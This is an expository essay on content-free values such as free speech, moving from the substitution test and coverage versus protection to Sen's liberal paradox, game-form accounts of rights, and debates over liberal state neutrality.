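# Content-free values such as free speech, and why their limits are disputed

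## What makes a value content-free

A content-free value protects or orders people's choices in some domain without prescribing which option they take. Free speech is an example, because someone who has a right to it may praise the king, mock him or talk about the weather. A substantive value, by contrast, ranks the options themselves. Loyalty is a substantive value, and it underlies a duty to praise the king, which fixes what a subject says about him. Piety and truthfulness are also substantive.

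Liberal constitutions rely heavily on content-free values, such as freedom of religion, free speech and majority rule. These values appeal to a society whose members disagree about God and politics. A Catholic and an atheist can both accept a right to worship or not without first agreeing on whether God exists. But each of these values has limits, and people who agree on the value in general often disagree bitterly about where those limits are.

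### The substitution test

To test whether a value is content-free, we can replace the message, faith or plan in a case with its opposite, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the value's verdict (permitted, forbidden, binding) changes. Formally, let D be a domain of options and let c be the circumstances, such as who acts, when, and how loudly. Let V(x, c) be the verdict on option x in those circumstances. The value is content-free in D if V(x, c) = V(y, c) for every x and y in D and every c. The verdict can depend on the circumstances but not on which option in D is chosen.

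In *Free Speech*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) imagined a rule under which people may praise the president but may not criticise him. The rule is not content-free, because replacing praise with criticism changes whether the speech is allowed. A right to free speech is content-free because it permits both. So is religious freedom, which protects a Catholic's mass, a Hindu's prayers and an atheist's decision not to worship. Under freedom of contract, a court enforces the sale of a horse whether the price is a thousand pounds or ten, and it respects a refusal to sell.

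Majority rule is content-free if the support behind an option counts as one of the circumstances, even though swapping the votes changes who wins. If sixty of a hundred members vote the same way on building a road, their decision binds everyone, whether they choose to build it or not and whatever the road's merits. A ban on blasphemy is not content-free, because it forbids a preacher to deny God but not to affirm God.

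Probably no right to free speech now in force passes this test on every subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* points out that some countries write an exception for blasphemy into their speech law, so punishing a blasphemer there does not breach the legal right. Such a right treats a pamphlet about taxes and its rebuttal alike, but not an atheist tract and its rebuttal. Limits unrelated to religion can fail the test too. Sunstein allows that American officials might stop someone from saying "kill that man" when violence is imminent while leaving others free to say the opposite, and that the law may forbid a businessman to propose fixing prices but not to argue against it.

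### Content-free in which domain?

A value can be content-free in one domain and substantive in a wider one. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued in *On the Distinction between Speech and Action* that any substantive free speech principle must protect speech more than other acts with equivalent consequences. American law lets the government regulate most human behaviour for any minimally rational reason, and in 1955 the Supreme Court upheld on that basis a rule that stopped opticians from fitting eyeglasses without a prescription. An official who wants to stop a political speech needs a far better reason, even if the speech would do as much harm as the eyeglasses. Free speech is therefore a substantive value over the domain of all acts, because whether the government may restrict an act can depend on whether it is speech, even when its effects are the same.

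A town that protects its street preachers has decided that their freedom to speak matters more than a quiet square and an easier day for the police. Someone who puts reverence or public order first will reject that decision, and pointing out that the town treats all preachers alike does not answer the objection. The town ranks only imposed silence low. The right also protects silence that people choose, which is why, under American doctrine, making schoolchildren pledge allegiance to the flag violates it.

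The test also applies only to verdicts, not to the reasons behind them, so a person can hold a content-free value for entirely substantive reasons. John Stuart Mill defended free speech mainly because open argument helps people find out what is true. Other philosophers defend it out of respect for each person's autonomy or as a part of democracy, and some because they distrust officials with the power to censor. Most of these reasons are substantive commitments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes liberals who object that autonomy is too partisan an ideal for a state that should stay neutral between ways of life. Whether a government may hold a content-free value for substantive reasons is part of the long debate over state neutrality.

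### Procedural, formal, neutral and content-independent

The terms "procedural", "formal" and "neutral" overlap with "content-free" but differ from it in meaning. Under a procedural value, such as majority rule or settling disputes by coin toss, people follow a set method for reaching a decision and accept whatever results. Free speech is content-free but not procedural, because speaking freely does not itself produce a decision. A formal requirement concerns the shape of a rule, for instance that laws apply to everyone alike. A law that everyone must praise the king meets that requirement but fails the substitution test. "Neutral" is the most ambiguous of these terms because it can describe either the reasons for a policy or its effects, and a content-free rule need not have neutral effects. For example, equal freedom to preach helps a religion that seeks converts more than one that does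 not.

A content-free value is most easily confused with a content-independent reason, a notion the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to analyse commands. On Hart's account, someone who issues a command intends it to count as a reason "independently of the nature or character of the actions to be done". Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, found this wording too loose and supplied a test. A parent tells a child to go to bed and, when the child asks why, answers "because I told you to". The child would also have to obey if the parent had said "eat your peas", but not if a stranger had told her to go to bed, so her obligation depends on who gave the order. On Adams's definition, a reason is content-independent if it involves a container, such as a command, promise or request, and changing what the container holds alters neither whether the agent has the reason nor how much it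 weighs. The content still determines which act the reason favours.

A content-independent reason may therefore leave the person it binds with no choice. The child, for example, has to eat the peas. If the king has genuine authority, his order to praise him binds his subjects just as an order to mend a bridge would, but it doesn't protect anyone's choice of words. Only the king has a choice, since he could have commanded something else. Freedom of contract involves both protected choice and content-independent reasons. The parties may settle on any terms they like before they sign, and afterwards the terms bind them because they agreed, however foolish the bargain.

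Most people think that an egregiously unjust law creates no moral obligation, whoever enacted it, so a law's content seems to matter once it is bad enough. Adams counts reconciling this view with Hart's notion of content-independence among the idea's most persistent puzzles.

### Coverage and protection

The limit of a content-free value is the point past which it no longer protects a choice. An act can fall past that limit because the right does not cover it, or because the right covers it but does not protect it. Much of Schauer's work was devoted to distinguishing the two. A right covers an act if it applies to the act at all, so that restricting the act needs special justification. It protects a covered act if the act is still immune from restriction after judges have weighed the competing reasons. In *The Coverage/Protection Distinction in the Law of Freedom of Speech*, Tushnet (2017)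 called the distinction an important part of American doctrine but said that recent Supreme Court decisions had put it under pressure.

A witness who lies under oath and a speaker who denounces a war at a rally both use words, but the right to free speech covers only the speaker's words. No judge in a perjury trial therefore asks whether the state's interest in honest testimony outweighs the witness's freedom of speech. A government that wants to silence the speaker, however, must produce a compelling reason, and if it cannot, his speech is protected as well as covered. Governments occasionally do have such a reason. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress criminalise legal advice to a terrorist organisation, even advice on how to pursue its aims peacefully. On one reading of that contested ruling, the advice had real value as free speech, but counter-terrorism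 outweighed it.

Schauer argued in *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* that courts do not weigh most speech in this way because, like perjury, it never comes within reach of the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the United States constitution. Amanda Shanor's essay for *In Tribute* (2026), a memorial collection for Schauer by Kendrick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, lists contracts, wills, fraud, and the bad grade that a public-school teacher gives for wrong answers. Yet the amendment does cover instrumental music and a modernist painting of a large red dot, which people would not ordinarily call speech.

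Schauer argued that no theory of free speech, whether it appeals to truth, democracy or autonomy, explains the boundary that American courts have drawn, and that politics, culture and historical accident explain more of it. Shanor (2018), in *First Amendment Coverage*, agreed that neither courts nor scholars had produced a coherent theory of the amendment's scope. This is a claim about one country's law, and a philosopher can reply that coverage *ought* to follow from the purposes of the right even where judges have departed from them. On that approach, threats and perjury are not covered because punishing them doesn't interfere with anything free speech is meant to achieve. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on first saying what the purposes of free speech are, and people disagree about that.

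Perjury also fails the substitution test. If the witness had told the truth instead of lying, she would have committed no crime, so the law of perjury serves truthfulness, a substantive value, by restricting speech based on its content. Hardly anyone objects to this, so dependence on content cannot by itself explain why some limits on speech are so divisive.

### Rules about speech, and hate speech

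Lawyers use two narrower terms for rules on speech. A content-neutral rule applies whatever the subject or message, like a ban on all speech in public parks between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. A viewpoint-neutral rule may single out a subject but does not favour one side on it, like a university's order that students not discuss an ongoing war. The parks rule applies the same way if one message is swapped for any other, but the university's order is only certain to do so if the swap is between two sides of the same question.

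An official can follow a content-neutral rule without believing that content is unimportant. In the collection by Kendrick and colleagues, Mark Tushnet imagines a supreme court that reviews local officials' decisions on permits for demonstrations. The court thinks the message is relevant because, for example, a march against the immigration laws may make those laws harder to enforce. But it finds that officials who consider the message keep giving it too much weight, and it cannot hear every appeal. So it orders them to ignore the message, since this produces fewer of what the court itself considers mistakes than asking them to judge each case on its merits. When the rule gives the wrong answer in a particular case, the court must either knowingly uphold a bad decision or make an exception. If it makes an exception, officials will invent others by analogy, and the rule will acquire more qualifications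 until little of it remains. Tushnet finds the strategy sound in theory but doubts that judges have the resolve to maintain it.

Pressure for an exception is especially strong with hate speech, roughly speech that attacks or stirs up hatred against people for a group trait such as race or religion. Most developed democracies have laws against it, but the United States does not. Hate speech is hard to define exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* borrows a scheme from the legal scholar Robert Post, who sorts definitions by whether they are based on the harm the speech does, the ideas it conveys, the words it uses or the dignity of its targets. A definition based on words covers slurs, including those that members of a group have reclaimed, but misses "Arabs out of France". A definition based on harm might cover that slogan as intimidating, but it might be unclear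 whether it also covers "Only French nationals should occupy France", which means much the same. A definition based on ideas would treat the two sentences alike, but somebody would have to separate hateful opinions from merely contentious ones. The dignity approach has the same difficulty. Post suggests relying on prevailing social norms, which minorities have had little power to shape.

Even people who accept the concept will disagree about cases. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* lists many doubtful ones, including blackface, the sentence "Bisexuals do not exist" and the denial of atrocities other than the Holocaust. Some scholars would avoid the problem by limiting what free speech covers. Brown reports in *The Free Speech Principle* that they classify certain racial slurs as threats or discriminatory conduct, so the slurs are not "speech" in the technical sense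 and a ban needs no special defence. Brown distinguishes classifications based on an independent idea of what speech is from those that depend on prior reasons for restricting the act. If a classification depends on such reasons, calling a slur "conduct" only restates the conclusion that the state may ban it.

The legal scholar Genevieve Lakier had shown that obscenity, libel and fighting words (insults likely to start a fight) had attracted free speech arguments for generations, although courts had placed them outside the right. In *Out of Range*, Schauer accepted her history but replied that these categories attract argument because they are borderline cases, with features of both covered and uncovered speech, and that the treatment of plainly uncovered speech has stayed the same. This explains why there are hard cases at the border, but not why some of these cases provoke much more anger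 than others. Can content-free values govern a society by themselves, or must substantive values settle where each of them stops? And why do people who share a content-free value fight over its limits, and over hate speech far more than over perjury?

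## Rights as control over a choice, and Sen's paradox

One way to test whether content-free values can govern a society by themselves is to write them as exact rules and check whether a society could follow them all at once. The economist Amartya Sen did this for personal liberty in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His rules concern social states, which are complete descriptions of a society, including what each person reads and the colour of their bedroom walls. He argued that if you prefer pink walls to white, you should have them, however many of your neighbours disagree.

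Sen turned this idea into a condition on social choice. Suppose two social states differ only in whether your walls are pink or white. You are decisive over the pair if, whichever state you prefer, society must not choose the other when your preferred state is available. A right of this kind passes the substitution test, since your preference prevails whether it is for pink or for white. Sen's condition of minimal liberty requires only that at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states.

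Sen combined this condition with the Pareto principle, which economists had seldom questioned. Under that principle, if everyone prefers x to y, society must not choose y while x is available. The principle is content-free too, because it applies to any unanimous preference, whatever it is about. He proved that no rule for social choice can satisfy both conditions for every set of preferences people might have.

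### The prude and the lewd man

Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two men who might read it. The prude would like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and thinks it a waste if nobody does. Three steps then eliminate every possibility:

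1. "Nobody reads it" and "the prude reads it" differ only in what the prude does, so he is decisive over that pair. He prefers that nobody read it, so society must not choose that he reads it.
2. "Nobody reads it" and "the lewd man reads it" differ only in what the lewd man does, so he is decisive over that pair. He prefers to read it, so society must not choose that nobody does.
3. Both men prefer the prude's reading it to the lewd man's reading it. By the Pareto principle, society must not choose that the lewd man reads it.

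The three rankings form a cycle. Nobody's reading the book ranks above the prude's reading it, which ranks above the lewd man's reading it, which ranks above nobody's reading it. The prude's reading ranks above the lewd man's only because each man has preferences about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, both would prefer the lewd man's reading the book to the prude's, and the lewd man could read it without violating either man's right or the Pareto principle.

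Sen concluded that someone with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle. He later proposed a way to restrict it, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura reconstructed and proved to work in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), a collection of his papers. The proposal needs at least one liberal, defined as a person who wants society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with everyone's preferences over their own protected matters. If the lewd man is a liberal in this sense, he has to consider the two men's rights, which together rank his reading the book above nobody's reading it, and nobody's reading it above the prude's. He therefore withdraws his preference that the prude read it instead of him. That preference was part of the unanimous agreement against his reading the book, so without it he can read the book. If neither man were a liberal, the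 conflict would remain.

### The conformist and the non-conformist

The philosopher Allan Gibbard published a second paradox in 1974, which does not involve the Pareto principle. He strengthened Sen's condition so that each person is decisive over every pair of states that differ only in that person's own private affairs. This extension seems natural, because if Ian may choose pink walls over white when his neighbours have yellow ones, it would be odd to deny him the same choice when theirs are blue.

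Gibbard's example used the colours of walls, and Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura retold it in 1992 with shirts. Two men each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants their shirts to match, and the non-conformist wants them to differ. From best to worst, the conformist ranks the outcomes as both in white, both in blue, only the other man in white, and only himself in white. The non-conformist ranks them as only himself in white, only the other man in white, both in white, and both in blue. Each man is decisive over any two outcomes that differ only in his own shirt.

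| Outcome | Who is decisive against it | What he prefers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Both in white | Non-conformist | Conformist in white, non-conformist in blue |
| Conformist in white, non-conformist in blue | Conformist | Both in blue |
| Both in blue | Non-conformist | Conformist in blue, non-conformist in white |
| Conformist in blue, non-conformist in white | Conformist | Both in white |

The fourth step leads back to the first outcome, so whatever the men wear, society has violated somebody's right. Suzumura showed that people can hold rights of Sen's kind together, whatever their preferences, only if the pairs of outcomes over which they are decisive do not form such a loop. To break this loop, a lawgiver would have to stop one of the men from being decisive over one of his pairs, although no pair looks less private than the others.

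Gibbard suggested that a person should have the right to get his way only if his preference is unconditional, for example if he prefers white to blue whatever the other man wears. This avoids the contradiction but weakens the right considerably. Neither man in the example has an unconditional preference, so neither could insist on his choice of shirt.

### Permitted actions instead of preferred outcomes

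Most people would say that nobody's rights are at risk in this story, since each man chooses his own shirt. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick had already made this point against Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If Nozick has a right to choose between living in Massachusetts and New York, and he chooses Massachusetts, society should no longer rank outcomes in which he lives in New York. In a passage that Suzumura quotes, Nozick wrote that the "exercise of these rights fixes some features of the world". Society then chooses among any possibilities that remain.

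Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura expressed this view with game forms, building on work by Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden. A game form lists the players, the actions open to each and the outcome of every combination of actions. Adding the players' preferences turns it into a game. On this account, a right gives its holder a set of permitted actions and forbids other people certain actions, such as forcing Nozick at gunpoint to move to New York. A right to speak about the king would permit a subject to praise him, mock him or say nothing, and would forbid the king's officers from jailing her for any of these.

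In the shirt example, each man may wear white or blue, and he chooses without knowing what the other man wants or will do. Suppose that both are cautious and pick the shirt whose worst result is least bad. The conformist might get his lowest-ranked outcome if he wears white, but nothing worse than his third if he wears blue, so he wears blue. The same reasoning leads the non-conformist to wear white. The conformist now wishes that he had worn white as well. If he is decisive between that outcome and the actual one, society has violated his right in Sen's sense, even though he chose his own shirt without interference and simply guessed wrong about what the other man would wear.

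A man who chooses his shirt settles one feature of the outcome, whereas decisiveness concerns whole outcomes, which also depend on what the other man does. The two ideas coincide if the non-conformist owns only a white shirt and the conformist knows it, because the conformist's choice then settles the whole outcome. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, therefore found that a weaker version of Sen's condition, which applies only when the two states are the only alternatives, fits the ordinary idea of a right to choose one's shirt.

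With more than two alternatives, decisiveness can also give a person too much power. If the conformist were decisive over both of his pairs, his preferences would rule out both outcomes in which the men's shirts differ. Owning two shirts doesn't give anyone that power, because it would require controlling what the other man wears. A referee suggested to Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura that people might also have a "right to be different". They replied that such a right means having no duty to dress like everyone else and suffering no penalty for dressing differently, so a man who tries to stand out and fails has not had his right violated.

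So if rights are permitted actions, all four outcomes are consistent with both men's rights. The cycle remains only in what the men want, because in every outcome one of them would like to change his shirt.

The game form also suits rights that do not depend on what their holder wants. Gaertner and his co-authors imagined a Hindu who longs for martyrdom and wants the government to execute him for his faith. If the government did so, it would still violate his right against religious persecution. Making him decisive between being executed and being left alone does not easily capture this right, because he prefers execution.

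### Outcomes, and what remains of the conflict with Pareto

Sen did not accept that rights are only about control over one's own actions. For example, a Hindu may have a right to be cremated according to Hindu rites, although he will be dead and unable to choose anything when the right applies. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura were convinced, and broadened their account to let another person act on the holder's behalf and do what he would have chosen. Pattanaik and Xu argued similarly that someone with many actions open to her has little freedom if they all lead to the same result, because people value choosing what to do mainly in the hope of affecting what happens. A petitioner who may word her petition as she likes gains little from this if officials burn every petition unread.

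The game form does not remove the conflict with the Pareto principle either. In Suzumura's version, the prude and the lewd man each have a copy of the novel and decide for themselves whether to read it. The prude ranks the outcomes from best to worst as follows: neither reads, only the prude reads, only the lewd man reads, both read. The lewd man's ranking is: both read, only the prude reads, only the lewd man reads, neither reads. Whatever the other man does, the prude prefers the outcome in which he leaves his own copy closed, and the lewd man prefers the one in which he reads his. This is a prisoner's dilemma: only the lewd man reads, although both men would have preferred that only the prude did.

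The two men could escape the paradox with a contract in which the prude promises to read the book and the lewd man promises not to. Harel and Nitzan proposed something similar for Sen's original version, which has one copy of the book. The men exchange their rights, so that each decides what the other reads. Suzumura objected that letting one man choose another's reading by his own tastes is paternalism, which liberals may think the worst kind of despotism. A simple exchange of promises is less open to this objection, since each man makes a commitment only about his own conduct. But a court would have to be willing to enforce the promises, and many people who accept contracts for horses would not want a court to order a man to read a novel or attend a church. Whether people may sign away such a choice is itself a question about which actions the law permits.

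Agreeing on the rules beforehand does not help either. In an example by Suzumura, two people choose between a system of rights that lets each pick a religion and one that imposes the same religion on both. Both prefer the freer system, one for the results he expects and the other because he thinks it is a fairer way to decide. Yet when they use those rights, they reach an outcome that both consider worse than another available one.

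In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List (2004) argued that Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom is formally so close to Sen's that it too is vulnerable to a version of the paradox.

A follower of Nozick can accept all this. If people exercise their rights and the outcome is one that nobody much likes, the outcome stands, and the Pareto principle applies only to matters that rights leave undecided. This position is consistent, but it ranks one content-free value above another, and neither value contains a reason for the ranking. The view that people's exercise of their rights matters more than getting them what they want is therefore a substantive judgement.

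### Who lists the permitted actions?

A game form lets a person choose from a list of actions, but its mathematics doesn't restrict what is on the list. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura noted that the same mathematics could describe a feud between two mafia families whose available actions are murder, abduction and arson. It could also describe a kingdom in which a subject's only permitted action is to praise the king. A game form represents a right only when somebody interprets its actions as those that law or morality allows, and it represents a content-free right only if those actions include mockery and silence as well as praise.

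The three economists asked how a society decides which actions to allow, called the question important, and set it aside. Sen took up this omission in 1992, and *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) quotes his reply: "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." He argued that the content of a game form and the reasons for it are what matter, and he thought that explaining them would bring back the considerations about outcomes with which he had started. He seems to be right, because a lawgiver who lets people choose their own shirts but not their neighbours' has already considered how each choice affects other people.

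Gotoh and colleagues imagine a smoker and a non-smoker in a public space where no convention settles whose wishes come first. Under one system of rights, the smoker decides whether to smoke, and the non-smoker must put up with it. Under another, the non-smoker decides whether to allow smoking, and the smoker must respect her answer. Both systems are valid game forms, and each gives somebody a content-free right. Liberty in the abstract does not favour either, because the first system protects a freedom to smoke and the second a claim to clean air. To choose between them, a legislator has to weigh the pleasure of smoking against the harm and annoyance of breathing smoke.

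Libertarians sometimes answer that property settles the matter. In *smoking and libertarianism* (Sen and Lester, 2007), J. C. Lester replies to a *Financial Times* article in which Sen attacked the idea that liberty requires unrestrained smoking. Lester argues that people who voluntarily enter premises where the owner allows smoking inflict any harm from the smoke on themselves. His reply gives the choice to a third person, the owner. This settles the question for a pub, but only by assuming a view of what ownership includes and when entering a place counts as consent. A waiter who needs the job might dispute that going to work there is consent. The reply also leaves open who should decide in a public square, which has no private owner.

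The list could also depend on how choices affect other people. Saari and Petron (2019) read Sen's cycles as showing where some people's choices impose difficulties on others, and one of their remedies makes a person decisive only if his choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" (serious ill effects on other people). Most people think about smoking in much the same way. But the prude also suffers when the lewd man reads the novel, and a theory based only on how people rank outcomes cannot distinguish his distress from that of an asthmatic in a smoky room. Anyone who thinks that the asthmatic's complaint should restrict other people's choices but the prude's should not must appeal to something besides their rankings.

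The list may also have to take account of motives. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employee who can practise Hinduism or Islam and an employer who can then keep him or fire him. Religious freedom allows the employer to fire him, but not because of his religion. One solution is to permit or forbid whole plans of action. The employer may plan to fire the employee whichever religion he practises, or to keep him either way, but may not plan to fire him only if he is a Hindu or only if he is a Muslim. The permitted plans are exactly those that pass the substitution test, since swapping one religion for the other does not change what the employer does. Pattanaik and Xu observe that this solution still relies on motives, because the forbidden plans are the ones from which an observer would infer an intention to penalise a faith.

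Even with a complete list, it can be unclear whether someone has violated a right. In another of Pattanaik and Xu's examples, a new law allows women to go out unescorted, and a husband resolves to punish his wife if she does. She stays at home. If she stays out of fear, he has violated her right. If she is deeply orthodox and would have stayed at home anyway, they think he has not, although his plan is equally impermissible in both cases. So the game form can specify her right without mentioning preferences, but a judge may need to know her preferences to decide whether her husband has violated it.

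In 1976 the economist M. J. Farrell proposed separating matters for private decision from matters for social choice before anyone adds up preferences. But he conceded, in a passage that Gotoh and colleagues quote, that nobody can draw the line "without value judgements and political disputation", since some people want to leave a great deal to individuals and others very little.

A society could still settle the list by a procedure. Gotoh and colleagues ask people to rank combinations of an outcome and the system of rights that produces it. They identify conditions under which a method for combining these rankings will select a system that guarantees everyone at least their purely private choices. Before the procedure begins, they classify matters as private, such as the choice of a shirt, or interactive, such as smoking. For interactive matters, the result depends on people's rankings, which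 will reflect their opinions about smoke.

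## Whether a state can be neutral or purely procedural

Whoever decides which choices the law protects needs reasons. Many liberal philosophers accept this but want to restrict those reasons. On their view, a state may act on ideas about justice, but it should stay neutral between conceptions of the good, which are views about what makes a life worth living. A monk, an opera singer and a man who lives for football have different conceptions of the good, and a neutral state would not favour any of them on the grounds that his or her way of life is the best.

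### The argument for neutrality

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasonable people disagree about the good life.
2. A state may coerce people only for reasons that they could reasonably accept.
3. So the state's reasons should not presuppose that one view of the good life is better than another.

The American philosopher John Rawls, who did most to develop this argument, thought people disagree about how to live because the evidence is complex and their different lives lead them to weigh it differently. A monk and an atheist can both reason carefully for years and still disagree. In *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls (1985) concluded that a public conception of justice should be as independent as possible of disputed religious and philosophical doctrines. For example, a state that defended religious freedom by claiming that no god exists would be giving believers a reason they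 reject.

Dworkin's *Liberalism* (1978) relied on equality instead, arguing that a government fails to treat its citizens as equals if it prefers one conception of the good, whether because officials think it superior or because more people hold it. Dworkin separated people's preferences about their own lives from "external" preferences about what others should do or have. Sen's prude has an external preference when he wants to keep a novel from the lewd man. Majority voting counts both kinds, so Dworkin wanted civil rights to remove some decisions from the majority, especially those that external preferences are likely to sway.

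In *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), Charles Larmore based neutrality on a rule for conversation. When people who have to solve a problem together disagree about something relevant, they should set the disputed belief aside and argue from beliefs they share. He thought they should do this rather than fight because they owe each other equal respect. He later acknowledged that this duty does not depend on anyone's agreement. The argument for neutrality therefore has a moral premise that is not neutral. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), Rawls likewise called his own principles of justice substantive and denied that his theory had to avoid all ideas of the good.

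Supporters of neutrality also disagree about how much it covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some apply it to every political decision and others only to constitutional issues or coercive laws. On the narrower views, a legislature might still fund a museum because its members think art is worth having.

### Aim, justification and effect

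A policy can be neutral in one sense and not in another. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, defines the main senses. Neutrality of aim forbids a state to adopt a policy in order to help or hinder a conception of the good. Neutrality of justification forbids it to base a policy on a judgement of such a conception's value. A state that subsidises a shrinking sect only to stop its members from rioting violates neutrality of aim but not neutrality of justification. Neutrality of effect is more demanding, because it requires the state to leave every conception of the good equally well off, if necessary by compensating those its policies disadvantage.

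Laws about weekly rest days show that a law can have a neutral aim and justification without having neutral effects. In *Braunfeld v. Brown* (1961), Orthodox Jewish merchants in Philadelphia challenged a law that closed their shops on Sundays. They already closed on Saturdays for their sabbath, so they lost two days' trade a week while Christian competitors lost one. The Supreme Court upheld the law because its purpose was to give everyone a common day of rest. If that was the real purpose, the law was neutral in aim and justification, but it still burdened the Jewish merchants more. Moving the rest day to Wednesday would have burdened Christians as well as Jews. Abolishing it would have suited people who like to shop at any time, at the expense of those who want a day when their friends and family are all free. Revolutionary France violated neutrality of aim when it moved the rest day to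 every tenth day, partly to weaken the Christian Sunday.

Official languages raise the same difficulty. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka points out that a state can do without an official church, but its courts and schools have to use some language. If the state chooses the majority's language to save money, it makes no judgement about which language or culture is better, but the minority's children have to learn a second language to succeed, and some will stop speaking their parents' language. Making the minority's language official too would not help speakers of a third language. To equalise the effects, the state would have to spend most per head on the smallest languages, until living in any of them was as easy as living in the largest.

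Quebec's language charter of 1977, which requires most children in publicly funded schools to be taught in French, is meant to preserve a French-speaking society. It also violates neutrality of justification if the reason for that aim is that French culture is especially valuable, but not if the reason is only that French speakers in North America have a fair claim to a secure language.

Rawls thought that trying to equalise effects was futile. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that defenders of neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, although Steven Wall has argued that they do so too quickly. Even basic liberties affect ways of life unequally. As Patten points out, a boring way of life would keep more followers if the law stopped people from leaving it. It is therefore unreasonable to demand equal effects from a liberal state. But the Philadelphia merchants still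 had a grievance, even though the Sunday law had an innocent purpose.

### Equal treatment

Neutrality of justification seems to permit too much. Patten imagines legislators who do not know whether the majority's religion is true but establish it as the state church because people will then be more willing to obey the law. They make no judgement about the religion's value, so their justification is neutral, yet most people would say they have taken sides.

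Patten's alternative, neutrality of treatment, requires a state's policies to be equally accommodating of rival conceptions of the good. It concerns how much the state helps or hinders each conception, regardless of the state's motives or the policy's effects. Suppose a council lets any group book a field for the team sport of its choice. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to ever hold a game. The policy is neutral in Patten's sense because both groups have the same right to the field. Taxing the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in a rival one at 25 per cent is not neutral, even if both remain as popular as before.

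A state can treat people equally by staying out of a matter, as it does when it separates church and state. It can also supply things that nearly everyone values, such as a fire brigade that serves both a synagogue and a bar, or provide comparable things for different groups, such as a skateboard park and a swimming pool. The Sunday closing law was not neutral by this standard. A law that let each worker choose one day off in seven would be much closer to neutral, but workers would lose their common day of rest. The state cannot stay out of language, so it has to provide for several languages, and officials must decide how many speakers justify a school.

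Patten defends equal treatment by imagining a council that spends general taxes on an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing comparable for anyone else. Residents who dislike lacrosse pay for other people's enjoyment and have less money for their own. He argues that the council has denied them a fair opportunity for self-determination, by which he means pursuing the conception of the good they actually hold.

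The same complaint applies when the state subsidises something that really is better. Some people will never enjoy opera, however generously the state supports it, and they still pay. Arneson (2003), in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, pronounced neutrality dead, and Patten discusses Arneson's case of a state that pays for opera out of a windfall, at no cost to taxpayers. Patten replies that the subsidy might draw audiences away from musicals, which could then become more expensive and worse for people who still prefer them. He accepts that a small subsidy might be right if opera would otherwise disappear, because he treats neutrality as a weighty consideration but not an absolute rule.

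A rival view of fairness holds that the state should help different conceptions of the good succeed equally. On this view, a government that gives everyone the same rights but lets unpopular conceptions fail is like a bystander who lets a bully beat up a weakling. Patten answers that hardly anyone thinks a council must make cricket as successful as softball, and that people with a fair share of resources are responsible for their own tastes. He admits that this depends on a disputed theory of justice, on which the state owes people fair resources and not equal satisfaction. His answer is convincing for cricket but less so for a sabbath, which believers regard as a duty and not a taste, and Patten himself gives religious commitments extra weight.

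### Is autonomy a view of the good life?

Patten openly bases neutrality on a value that is not neutral, and he compares this to Mill's defence of free speech. Basing neutrality on such a value is open to the objection that the state has already taken a side.

Joseph Raz pressed the objection in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Liberals often defend neutrality by appealing to autonomy, the ideal of shaping one's own life. A state that acts on this ideal favours it over the view of a woman who thinks that a good life consists in obeying God or her elders. Raz wanted the state to promote autonomy openly, and he argued that autonomy requires an adequate range of valuable options. In his example, a man trapped in a pit has enough food to survive and can decide when to eat, sleep and scratch his ear, but these choices hardly make him autonomous. A government that promotes autonomy should therefore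 ensure that worthwhile options exist, including some, such as marriage, that nobody can create alone because they depend on public recognition.

Patten doubts that this justifies much favouritism. Modern societies offer thousands of options. Raz himself later wrote that nearly all societies have an adequate range, but that many deny it to foreigners, the poor and other groups. A state can remedy that by ending discrimination and redistributing money, without judging which ways of life are best.

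Rawls responded by no longer relying on autonomy as an ideal of life. A devout woman can accept that the law should let her leave her church without believing that leaving would be admirable. Dworkin's later work, by contrast, did draw on an ideal of life. According to *Liberal Equality*, he interpreted living well so that it would fit with justice and help to shape it. Jonathan Quong, who defends Rawls's approach, objects that states which promote better ways of life are manipulative, paternalistic and illegitimate. Billingham argues in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* that some ways of promoting them can avoid all three objections.

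Raz's objection succeeds against anyone who thinks neutrality has no substantive basis, but Patten never claimed this. Patten has more trouble answering people who reject self-determination. On his view, the state owes no neutral treatment to conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. He argues that people who hold them contradict themselves if they demand for themselves what they would deny to others. Rawls discusses a similar problem in the case of intolerant sects. But a believer who thinks only the true faith deserves the state's support is not asking for equal treatment, so he does not contradict himself. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander goes further and argues that liberal neutrality is impossible.

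### Disagreement about justice

Even a state that is neutral about the good life has to take a position on justice, because it must set some level of tax and either permit or forbid abortion. People disagree about these matters too. In *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, Fowler and Stemplowska (2014) ask why, if reasonable disagreement prevents the state from promoting piety, it doesn't also prevent it from promoting equality.

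Gerald Gaus holds that a state may act on a principle of justice only if every reasonable person has a reason to prefer it to all the alternatives. Quong objects that such a state could do almost nothing. Everyone might agree that people should have their fair share, but they would disagree about any particular tax.

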